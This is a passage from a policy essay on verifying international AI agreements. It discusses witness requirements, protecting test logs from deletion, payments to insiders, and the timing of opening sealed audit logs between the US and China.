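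An agreement can also set a minimum number of witnesses. The same paper proposes regular statements in which at least five employees from different divisions confirm that nobody is doing banned research. A safety report could likewise name five people who have read the test logs. A government could choose five loyal officials, but at least those five would know if the report contradicted the logs. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring, and an AI agreement could treat deleting test logs as a form of interference.

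Rewards for insiders are a harder case, because paying a rival's engineers to reveal secrets looks like recruiting spies. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may see a formal programme as legitimate, unlike espionage, if it has agreed to the programme and to the limits on what employees may say. That seems right, but it doesn't cover a government that offers money and asylum without the other's agreement. The other government would probably call this incitement to treason, watch its engineers more closely and perhaps leave the dialogue. It is safer to begin with logs and weights, and to add rewards only when both governments have accepted them.

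Audits may also come too late if AI advances quickly. A vault sealed in late 2026 for five years would open in late 2031. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their research and development by 2028. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99% of such tasks by 2032. These dates are uncertain, since IFP adds that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup in AI progress as of August 2026. But a state's leaders who believe them will not fear an audit in 2031.

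The governments could shorten the wait by opening the logs when a newer version replaces the model, which may take less than a year. They could reveal the counts of successes first and the prompts later. For the impatient state, opening the logs after one year instead of five lowers the required penalty from 4.8 to 1.7 times the gain. A developer would resist an earlier opening mainly because it reveals more recent secrets. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. Sealing is the easiest measure to start with, because a government can publish a hash today and negotiate the opening date later, but it can't seal a test retroactively.
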